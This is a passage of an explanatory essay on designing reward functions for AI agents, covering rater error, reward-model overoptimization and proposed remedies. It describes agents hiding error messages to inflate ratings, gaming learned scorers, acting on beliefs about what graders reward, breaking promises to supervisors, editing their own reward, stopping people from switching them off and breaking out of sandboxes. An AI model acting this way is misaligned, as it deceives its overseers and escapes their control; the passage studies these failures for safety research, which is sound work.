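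Their main example is a software assistant that has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The user sees only a log. To the user, the driver alone is worth 1, both packages are worth 11, and a failed attempt at CUDA brings the total to −4. The assistant can also hide the error message from a failed attempt, but the user dislikes the hiding, so the total is then −5. When the log mentions only the driver, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

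The table compares a user who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 50% with one who thinks it is 90%. The figures follow from Lang and colleagues' formulas, and the highest value in each column is in bold.

| After installing the driver | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
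| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The 4.5 is the average of two equally likely outcomes. If CUDA works, the user sees a result worth 11. If it fails, the user sees a log that mentions only the driver and values it at −2, midway between 1 and −5. The assistant therefore learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. Showing errors would look better only if the user thought the probability of a hidden error was above five in six.

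With the more suspicious user, the assistant should stop, because CUDA nearly always fails. But stopping looks like a cover-up to this user, so the assistant makes a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is overjustification. When CUDA works less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best, so telling raters to be more suspicious is not a general solution.

The robot in Byrnes's design can hide things even more simply, because its own camera supplies the frames. If someone in front of it burns a hand, that frame scores −3.5 under the weights that gave the dinner among friends 5.75. A view of an empty corner scores 0, so the robot can gain 3.5 points by turning away. A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a similar worry, that an AI could arrange events so that it never witnesses the harm it causes.

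Lang and colleagues tested a training method that accounts for what the rater believes. It found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where standard training had failed to, although they attributed one of the three successes to luck. The method requires exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, and even then the rater's answers may leave some values undetermined. If a rater can't tell two outcomes apart, their answers can't show how much better one is than the other.

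Lang and colleagues also mention combining cheap judgements of partial views with expensive judgements of full ones. For a household robot, designers could have raters judge some events from cameras that the robot can't move. Raters could also question the agent about what they missed, but that helps only if its answers are true.

### Do faces show feelings?

Under Byrnes's rubric, raters judge whether nearby people are experiencing joy, but they can see only how much joy those people show. The designers therefore have to assume that people who show joy feel it.

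*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on what faces reveal about anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The largest analysis it cites pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. The intensity of the face correlated at 0.31 with the measure of the emotion. Faces therefore carry some information, but people who had an emotion usually made a different face or none.

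How likely a smiling person is to be happy matters more for a reward than how likely a happy person is to smile. Suppose a person is happy in 200 of 1,000 moments and smiles in 22% of those, which makes 44 smiles. If they also smile in 2% of the other 800 moments, that adds 16 smiles, and they are happy during 73% of their smiles. If they instead smile in 10% of the other moments, that adds 80 smiles, and the share drops to 35%. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report how often the expected face appears without the emotion, so the true figure is largely unknown.

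Researchers in two studies of judo fighters looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the lips and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people regard as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with somebody. Interaction with an audience predicted the winners' smiles better than their reported happiness did. A robot in the room is also an audience, so some of the smiles it records may be polite ones.

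Barrett and colleagues conclude that these faces aren't reliable or specific enough to infer a person's emotional state from. Other researchers replied that expressions can be meaningful without matching six emotions one to one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They want researchers to measure voices, heads and bodies as well as faces.

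A large experiment supports part of that reply. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports on people's reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. Average expressions predicted average feelings about each video with "remarkable accuracy", but individuals varied widely, and many expressions were subtler in Japan. Faces may therefore be a much better guide to which film an audience enjoyed than to how one resident feels about a robot. Hiring more raters wouldn't fix this, because the accuracy came from averaging across the people who watched the videos, not across raters.

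Joy may be one of the easier emotions to label. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only happiness, fear and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial expressions. Observers also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenarios, which is a good reason to show raters what led up to a reaction.

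Raters' backgrounds affect which emotion they see in a face. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) compared Hadza and American participants, who named the emotion in six posed faces. The Americans mostly gave the expected words, but the Hadza participants did no better than chance on four of the six faces. For a scowl, 65% of the Hadza participants gave the expected answer, anger, but anger was also their most common answer for a wrinkled nose.

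The answer format also matters. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence that people in developed countries recognise the expected emotions. They rate it as moderate to strong when people choose from a list of words, but only weak to moderate when people use their own words. An item that contains the word "joy" could therefore make raters agree more than they would without the suggestion.

### Observers' labels and people's own reports

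Designers can test raters more directly by asking the people in the clips how they felt. *Stable Across Time and Targets?* describes one such method, the Emotional Accuracy Test. People record themselves talking about an important event in their lives, watch the recording, and rate how strongly they felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6. Observers rate the speaker's emotions from the same video on the same scales. If the speaker rated their sadness 2 and an observer rated it 5, the error is 3. Designers could check a rubric in the same way, but they would need to add items for joy, which is not among the ten emotions.

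Labels may be less accurate for some people than for others. *Do you feel me?* (2024) measured how accurately participants judged the emotions of autistic and non-autistic narrators in video clips. For happiness, the average accuracy score was 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sadness, the scores were 0.91 and 0.86. The differences for anger, fear and neutral clips were not significant. A robot trained on such labels would have a less accurate reward around autistic people, though these scores don't show whether participants overestimated or underestimated the autistic narrators' happiness.

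*Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* (Flykt, Dewari and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who are good at recognising expressions are also good at inferring what somebody is thinking and feeling. The 101 participants included therapists, other helping professionals and people in unrelated jobs. The two skills were only weakly related, and the evidence for any relation was limited to judging feelings from sound alone. Designers who are hiring raters would therefore do better to test them on clips of people whose reported thoughts and feelings are known than to give them a quick test on faces.

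Items about character have a similar problem. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* compared observers' ratings with people's descriptions of their own personalities. In occupational interviews with 55 people, the ratings and self-descriptions correlated at 0.41 for extraversion and 0.33 for agreeableness. The correlations for four other traits, including honesty and humility, were not significant after correction for the number of tests. People may have little chance to show honesty in a short interview, and they have even less chance in a five-second clip.

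People's own reports are also an imperfect standard, because some people don't notice their feelings or have trouble putting them into words. Barrett and colleagues also found no bodily or brain measurement that reliably identifies a particular emotion, so these studies compare one human judgement with another. Still, when a resident says they are miserable and three strangers rate them as cheerful, designers should normally believe the resident.

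### Whose standards?

Even raters who saw everything and knew how everybody felt would have to decide what counts as decent conduct. This problem was central to the dispute over Delphi. *A Word on Machine Ethics* objected that Delphi could only reproduce its labellers' opinions, although its answers read as verdicts about what people ought to do. The paper also called for research on machine ethics to focus on technology that people already use or soon will, and to make clear who is accountable for it.

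In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi's creators defend it as a descriptive project that predicts how people would commonly judge a situation, and acknowledge that it has biases and inconsistencies. They also argue that language models not trained on moral judgements judge much worse, so leaving those judgements out of the training data doesn't make a system neutral.

This is a fair defence of a model that answers questions, provided its users understand that they are getting common opinion. It is weaker for a scorer that controls behaviour, because acting on an accurate prediction of common opinion can still harm someone. Suppose a man asks a household robot where his wife has gone, and the robot won't tell him. If most raters think a husband is entitled to know, they will rate the clip low, and the robot will learn to tell him, whatever the consequences for his wife.

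The critics' objection also applies to the alternatives. If designers write the standards, the robot follows their opinions instead of the raters', and there are usually fewer designers than raters. One way to reduce the problem is to use ratings only for conduct that people from very different backgrounds condemn. That would stop a robot from hitting people, but it wouldn't help with the husband's question. Another way is to ask raters about facts, such as whether anybody was hurt, and settle the value judgements separately and openly.

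### Adding up moments

An agent that adds up the scores of separate frames treats the value of a day as the sum of the values of its moments. Christiano and colleagues similarly treated the value of a clip as the sum of the rewards for its steps. They note that this could mean modelling the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. This probably does little harm with clips of one or two seconds.

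Over longer periods, the order of events and the connections between them matter, and scores for single frames can't capture these. Suppose a robot promises in the morning to visit a lonely man at six, then spends the evening at a party. The morning frames show a pleased man and the evening frames show cheerful people, so every frame deserves a high score. But the robot has broken its promise, which can only be seen by considering the morning and evening together.

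Raters could judge the whole day instead, but that brings back the problem of dividing one label among many moments. Designers could also give the raters and the scorer a record of what the robot has promised, but they would still need to think of every other connection that matters, such as debts, apologies and secrets.

Adding up scores lets good moments offset bad ones, just as joy can offset pain within a frame. At the scores used above, about 37 seconds of dinner among friends offset a minute of having a burnt hand, whichever comes first. But many people think a life that goes from misery to comfort is better than one with the same moments in reverse order.

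### People on heroin who praise the machine

Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and puts them on morphine and heroin drips. They become so delirious that they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. He gives the scene 10 for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. His scale starts at 1, so with that as the pain rating and the same weights as for the dinner, the score is

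S = 0.25 × (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) − 1 = 9.0

The dinner scored 5.75, and the highest score this rubric can give is 9.0.

This can happen without any rater making a mistake. The people are in company, seem joyful and are praising the machine, and nobody appears to be in pain. Raters would notice the straps, but none of the five items covers them. If raters also had to judge whether the robot was treating these people well, almost all would say no. The robot would then get higher ratings by drugging the food instead, because raters couldn't see the drug.

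The designers wouldn't have noticed this problem in the original footage. Suppose that in 99.9% of ordinary clips of people beaming and praising somebody, those people are doing well, and in the rest they are dangerously intoxicated. Like the robot that blocked the door, this robot can make a rare scene common. If intoxicating people with a drip is cheaper and more reliable than hosting a dinner party, every new clip may show intoxicated people. Unlike in the door example, the scorer could still predict every rating correctly, so this would happen even without the errors on unfamiliar input that Byrnes also worries about.

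Byrnes says it doesn't immediately follow that the AI would do this, for much the same reason that he isn't trying to get heroin himself. In LeCun's design, for example, the critic learns from costs the agent has already experienced, so an agent that has never drugged anyone might not expect the high score. A planner that applied the scorer to a wide range of predicted futures would be more likely to find that score. Byrnes later called the scene one of a nearly infinite number of odd cases in which the classifiers would give undesired results.

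### Is the outcome bad?

A commenter under the essay questioned whether the people on heroin are worse off. By Byrnes's description, they have more pleasure than before and approve of their new lives. Someone who thinks only welfare matters, and that it consists of pleasure or satisfied desires, may have to say they are better off than most people today. The commenter listed seven ways to avoid this conclusion, including giving less weight to desires that people acquire later, counting some goods as valuable whether or not anyone wants them, and forbidding actions people haven't consented to.

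Byrnes replied that he was strongly against strapping people into beds, but didn't want to debate theories of welfare there. He added that hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter, would also regret switching on such a system. But the theories do affect the rubric.

| Theory of welfare | What the rubric should ask | Verdict on the people on heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure: a life goes well if it feels good | How pleasant or unpleasant is each person's experience, and how long does it last? | Good, if the pleasure is real and lasts |
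| Desire: a life goes well if the person gets what they want | What does each person want, and has it happened? | Depends on whether desires formed under the drug count |
| Objective list: a life goes well if it contains certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom | How much of each good does the person have? | Bad, because they have lost their freedom and much of their understanding |

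If the pleasure theory is right, three of Byrnes's five items should be dropped, because interaction, company and praise matter only if they make somebody feel better. The joy item would have to be about what people feel, so their own reports would be better evidence than strangers' ratings. Adding up moments would be much less of a problem, at least for hedonists who think equal pleasures count equally whenever they occur.

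If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, as desire theories hold, video is a poor source of labels. A mother may want above all for her son abroad to be safe, and a camera in her kitchen can't show whether he is. Raters would need to know what she wants and what has happened to him. Designers would also have to decide when to ask her what she wants. She can refuse the drip if they ask before the robot acts, but asking afterwards gives the robot a reason to change her desires.

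An objective list fits most easily into a rubric with several items, and Byrnes's item on company could stay as a rough measure of friendship. But the designers have to choose the list and the weights, so they again have to decide whose standards to use. A ban on acting without consent would work better as a hard limit than as another item, because high marks for joy and company could outweigh an item.

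The original rubric can fail whichever of these theories is right. Suppose a robot hurts anyone who looks unhappy near it, and people have learned to gather round, smile and praise it. Raters who don't know about the threat give four 10s and a 1 for pain, so the score is again 9.0. But the scene is bad on all three theories, because the people feel dread, want to leave and aren't free to.

A later comment in the same discussion suggested a different target, in which the AI would predict how people today would judge an outcome if they were properly informed about it, including how it came about, and if nobody had coerced or manipulated them. The commenter acknowledged that this might hold back moral progress by locking in present opinions, and that it could be hard to make an AI pursue this target even if the AI understood it. Byrnes agreed that it was easy to improve on "perceiving joy in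 nearby humans", but said he knew of no proposal that gave strong reason to expect a safe result. To collect labels for this target, designers would have to tell raters about the drip or the threat as well as the smiling faces.

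## What happens when a capable agent pursues the score?

Even if the raters' labels matched the intended value perfectly, an agent would pursue the scorer's output, not the labels. The better the agent is at finding high scores, the more the outcome depends on how the scorer rates things no rater has seen. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2006 and 2008, when nobody could build either the scorer or the agent.

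### Tiny molecular smiley faces

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's 2001 proposal to have machines learn to recognise human happiness, then hard-wire that recognition into powerful machines as their values. He asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. The pictures would take fewer resources to make than happy people, and far more of them would fit.

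Hibbard (2006) replied by email that engineers will be able to build an expression recogniser more accurate than people by the time they can build a superintelligence. He wrote that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it, and that Yudkowsky should not assume "such a poor implementation" of the idea.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered with a story that he had never managed to trace and that may not be true. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. In the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

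Both rules fitted every label, and so did a vast number of others. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to the power of that number. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with images of two by two pixels. There are 16 of these images and 65,536 ways to divide them. If people label ten, six remain unlabelled, and 2⁶ = 64 of the divisions agree with every label.

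Which of these rules a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. Yudkowsky also argues that people decide what counts as a smile partly by consulting what they want. Hibbard would refuse to count a molecular face as a smile because he doesn't want a galaxy full of them, but somebody sorting artworks would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile. If the training photographs contain no borderline cases, the labels don't reflect the considerations people would use to decide them.

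The counting argument establishes that labels alone don't determine the concept, but not that a network will learn the one that includes molecular faces. The argument applies to all learning from examples, yet networks classify new photographs well, because no real learning algorithm treats the 64 rules as equally likely.

### Telling the difference and rewarding it

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were mostly answering different questions. Hibbard claims that a sufficiently capable machine can tell a smile from a picture of one, while Yudkowsky doubts that the rule that sets the machine's goal will make the same distinction. Both can be right, because the machine's knowledge and its goal are separate parts of it.

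Suppose the world model correctly predicts that people would not call a certain pattern of molecules a smile, but the frozen scorer gives the pattern 9.8 out of 10. A planner that looks for high scores will make the pattern. Its accurate knowledge of molecules and people only helps it do so efficiently. Similarly, someone can know that a sweetener contains no sugar and still enjoy the taste.

Hibbard's original design makes this gap likely, because "relatively simple machines" learn to do the recognition, and what they learn is then hard-wired into more complex machines. His reply narrows the gap by assuming that engineers will build the recogniser with the technology of the superintelligent era. The gap would reopen if the agent kept learning and the hard-wired recogniser did not.

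Hibbard was right on the first question for ordinary cases. Today's general models that take in images and text can distinguish a living person smiling from a statue or a yellow cartoon face. If designers built a scorer on such a model and added some cartoon faces with low ratings to its training data, the scorer would probably reject cartoon faces. The molecular smiley face is therefore a poor prediction of the particular mistake a modern scorer would make.

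But a scorer doesn't necessarily use every distinction that the model underneath it can make. RoboReward was built on a pretrained vision-language model, and it still gave top marks to robots that had picked up the wrong object. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also says little about pictures that an agent has searched out because they score well. And better vision can't decide cases on which people have no settled view, such as whether a smile on a realistic video of a dead relative should count. (Yudkowsky adds that even a flawless smile detector would fail, because an agent could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.)

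### Byrnes's two generalisation problems

In a design with a critic, the same difficulty occurs twice, as Byrnes explains:

1. The scorer has to generalise from the labelled clips to whatever the agent perceives later.
2. The critic has to generalise from the costs that the agent has already experienced to the costs of plans it has never tried.

Both problems are distribution shifts, but worse than the usual kind. If a robot moves from a sunny house to a dark one, its scorer will make more mistakes, scoring some things too high and others too low. When the agent chooses what to look at and which plan to follow, its search favours the options that are scored too high. Byrnes therefore calls both problems adversarial, with the agent as the adversary.

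In his example of the first problem, an agent gets good scores from watching films of happy people because the Prosociality Score Model wrongly responds to them. The agent starts to make its own films. While adjusting the settings in a video editor, it finds that certain changes to the texture of the picture produce extraordinarily high scores, so it plays the result in a loop, even though nobody in the film is any happier. The agent has found an adversarial example for one of its own networks, meaning an input that makes the network give a badly wrong answer.

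Even an agent that is only playing a strange film has a reason to stop people once it realises they may want to switch the film off. Byrnes similarly argues that LeCun's drives concerning battery charge, pain and curiosity each give an agent a motive to control its surroundings so that people can't interfere.

The second problem can arise without any strange pictures. Suppose a critic compares plans that are all equally good, and its estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans looks 1.5 points better than it is. The best-looking of 1,000 looks 3.2 points better, and the best-looking of a million 4.9. The critic is equally accurate in all three cases, but an agent that considers more plans is misled more. Byrnes worries most about agents that can invent technology, since they can choose among plans unlike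 anything in the critic's experience.

The critic learns from its mistakes after the agent has carried out a plan and the real consequences follow. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes points out that this learning comes too late for some plans, such as the agent copying itself to other computers or editing its own reward function.

An inaccurate critic can also protect an agent from a bad reward function. Byrnes's example is people who refuse an addictive drug because they foresee the addiction and want to avoid it, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids and so effectively edits the reward. This is good for them, but it should worry a designer, because an agent that does the same no longer pursues what its frozen scorer rewards.

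Byrnes accepts that the first problem might be less severe if the scorer read the world model's internal state instead of raw video, since that state might, for instance, represent a film as a film. He sees no reason to think the problem would disappear.

### How the true score rises and falls

Byrnes's examples are imaginary, but researchers have measured the effect in language models. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 series. Those models are now outdated, but later work still uses the paper's method and formulas.

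Researchers can't see a true score fall while a learned score rises unless they can measure the true score, and doing that with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large scorer, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a small scorer and checked the results with the large one.

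They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the small scorer picks its favourite.

To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the new policy had moved from the starting one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(P_new / P_start), over what the new policy does

P_new and P_start are the probabilities of the same answer under the new and starting policies. If the starting policy produces an answer once in 10,000 tries and the new one produces it every time, the divergence is log 10,000, or 9.2. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000.

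With d for the square root of the divergence, the true score R followed these curves, measured from a starting score of zero:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The number a describes the early gains and b how strongly they turn into losses. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the first formula gives:

| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
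| True score | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | **2.5** | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

The true score peaks at d = a/2b = 5. By d = a/b = 10 it has fallen back to its starting value, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before optimisation. The learned score, meanwhile, keeps rising roughly in a straight line. Halving b would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the start.

These values of a and b are only illustrative. With best-of-n selection, reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

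The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. A given d isn't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further for the same improvement.

Random error can't explain the fall in the true score. If the learned score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, each extra point of learned score brings, on average, half a point of true score. The true score then rises more slowly than the learned one but never falls. For it to fall, the scorer's errors must change as the agent's behaviour becomes less like the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It continues to give longer answers higher scores even after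 the extra length stops helping.

Larger scorers had lower values of b, and more labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial gain, but reusing the same comparisons four times brought none. Policy size mattered little; policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance.

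That last result offers little reassurance about capable agents. Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, and they warn that none of their models could deliberately manipulate a scorer. They expect the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Later measurements

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate scorer, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

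The number of labels limits how much optimisation a scorer can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true score can be at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the logarithm is 5.3 and the gain can't exceed 3.3. Allowing a divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise that limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the labels raises the limit only to 3.5.

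Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter model, rather than human labels, as the source of truth, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and no reinforcement learning. The best true score that each scorer could deliver grew almost exactly as the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest scorer nearly as well, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows a square root.

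A scorer that is more accurate on a fixed test can be worse for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train models to write stories. The reference was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes, which it matched on 79% of new pairs. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered at once, but those that answered at once trained better writers in seven of eight comparisons.

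With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating by the reference peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the last measured step. A writer trained with a version of that judge from before the judge's special training was rated 542 at that step. In another test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. When the judges reasoned, the largest writer peaked around step 130, a medium-sized one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end, at about step 460. Capable agents may therefore find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though training steps don't measure the same thing as Gao and colleagues' divergence.

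The writers may have exploited the reference too. In one setting, 94% of a writer's stories began with the same line when its rating was highest. Raychev and colleagues also asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories from writers trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the story from the writer trained with quick judges in 42 pairs, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

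*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises wider evidence that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, reaching a higher learned score but a lower true one, and that larger scorers are harder to exploit. Improving the agent without improving the scorer is therefore likely to make this exploitation worse.

### Models that pursue what the grader rewards

In all these experiments, the agent drifts towards its scorer's mistakes because training rewards this. A model that understands its situation can also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for this in July 2026.

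In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. These taught the first copy that graders reward one style of Python code while the company's leaders prefer another, and taught the second copy the reverse. The grader gap is how often the first copy then wrote code in the first style, minus how often the second copy did. Rates of 90% and 4%, for example, would give a gap of 86 points. A model that follows only the leaders' preferences would produce a negative gap.

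Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed close to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient.

The same thing happened in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finished tasks. That belief had made little difference early in training.

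The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One open model had a mean gap of 33 points, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86. A second model trained to cheat changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that the training had affected it less deeply.

Apollo Research concludes that models like this may act against their developers' intentions when they believe it will bring more reward. The result comes from unfinished models with planted beliefs, so it doesn't show how often released models behave this way. But it makes good behaviour under a score harder to interpret. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model behaved better after OpenAI rewarded it for traits such as truthfulness. A model could learn to show those traits for their own sake or because it expects somebody to grade them, and its behaviour would look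 the same in both cases until the grading stopped.

### Using several scorers

Designers can train several scorers and have the agent act on the lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three scorers rate a dinner among friends at 5, 6 and 6, and an edited film at 10, 9 and 2. An agent that used the averages, 5.7 and 7, would choose the film, while one that used the lowest scores, 5 and 2, would choose the dinner.

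Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles and other deliberately pessimistic scoring among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Scorers trained on the same clips tend to make the same mistakes, so taking the lowest score doesn't help if all three give the film a 10.

Five scorers also take five times the computing, so a planner that needed 2,000 scores before each move would need 10,000. Scores also vary for unfamiliar actions whether they are good or bad, so a robot that rated each action by its lowest score might never try an unusual act of kindness.

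### Staying on familiar ground

The usual precaution with language models is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model diverges from its starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Divergence measures how different behaviour is, not how harmful it is. Suppose the starting policy of the robot that blocked a door to keep its guests from leaving would do this once in 10,000 visits. Blocking the door every time has a divergence of 9.2, so a limit of 4 forbids it. But blocking it on half of all visits has a divergence of only 3.9, which the limit allows. Gao and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small divergence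 limit.

The penalty can also lower quality. Raychev and colleagues tested different penalty strengths with one of their quick judges. The reference's rating of the writer peaked at 357 with the strongest penalty and at 1,122 with the weakest, which was one-fiftieth as strong. The weakest penalty did no visible harm during that run, but it might have in a longer one.

Byrnes objects that the obvious versions of this remedy would cripple an agent's ability to learn new things, make new connections and do research. A cure for a disease and a new way to deceive a scorer are both far from what the raters have seen. He thinks the remedy contains the kernel of a promising idea but doesn't know how to turn it into a plausible plan. His objection is strongest for the agents he has in mind, which are supposed to make discoveries. A robot that only serves dinner loses less by staying within what its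 raters have seen.

### Training on the scorer's mistakes

In adversarial training, designers look for inputs that the scorer rates too highly, have people label them, and retrain the scorer. This would deal with cartoon faces and the textured film. But after Baldo and colleagues corrected the known faults, their counselling model found mostly different ones. Byrnes expects the same of more capable agents. He considers making scorers resist deliberately chosen, highly unfamiliar inputs an unsolved problem, one that designers can't simply patch once they have an example.

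Training a model against its own bad behaviour could also teach it to conceal what triggers that behaviour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment in which adversarial training could have this effect on models with a hidden trigger. The experiment concerned an agent, not a scorer, but designers who use a scorer's findings to train the agent could run into the same problem.

Byrnes's essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) compares a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one. In practice they are the same penalty, because a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects. Searching harder for lies catches more of them, but it also gives the agent more practice at telling lies that nobody catches. The main cost of labelling is labour, and for some plans money can't buy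 the labels, because no rater could say whether the plan was good.

### Optimising less

If the true score rises and then falls, designers can stop before the peak. In the table above, stopping at d = 4 gives 96% of the best possible result, and stopping at d = 3 gives 84%. On this curve, stopping a little early lowers the true score much less than going too far. But designers don't know where the peak is unless they keep asking people about the agent's latest behaviour. In Raychev and colleagues' work, the peak came anywhere between step 130 and the end of training, and it couldn't be identified from the judges' scores.

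Aouad and colleagues propose letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons then raises the budget by only about 0.7, which may be too little to be useful for an agent meant to do remarkable things.

Designers can also limit how closely the critic learns to match the reward, so that it doesn't learn to exploit the reward's errors. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting. He thinks the simplest version, switching off the critic's learning after a fixed time, is too crude to work. A more selective version could help, but the agent's goals would then depend on the order in which it learned things, and it would have to extend half-formed goals to new situations.

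A commenter on Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) prefers to limit how much the agent values extra resources, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley on risk-averse AI. Suppose an agent values an amount x of resources at 1 − e⁻ˣ, which can never exceed 1. A guaranteed payment of 3 is worth 0.95 to it, while a 90% chance of a billion is worth only 0.90, so it takes the payment instead of trying to seize more. Byrnes doubts that this would help with work that people can't check. An agent that wants a guaranteed payment also has reason to give advice that sounds good, whether or not it is right.

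### Where LeCun and Byrnes stand now

LeCun proposes built-in guardrails, but he told *Fortune* that he doesn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He also said he has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents got into outside computer systems. He called the incidents preventable and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents during tests. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

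The incidents don't test his proposal, since those agents had neither the architecture nor the built-in guardrails he recommends. Better sandboxes would also have prevented the damage. But if an agent breaks into somebody else's computers while doing exactly what is needed to meet the objective it was given, that objective is missing something. A sandbox doesn't add what is missing, and a household robot can't do its job inside one.

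His confidence is most convincing for a guardrail that a sensor can check, such as a limit on the force of a robot's arm, because there is no network for the agent to exploit. For empathy, he has not explained how to build a recogniser that a capable planner could not exploit.

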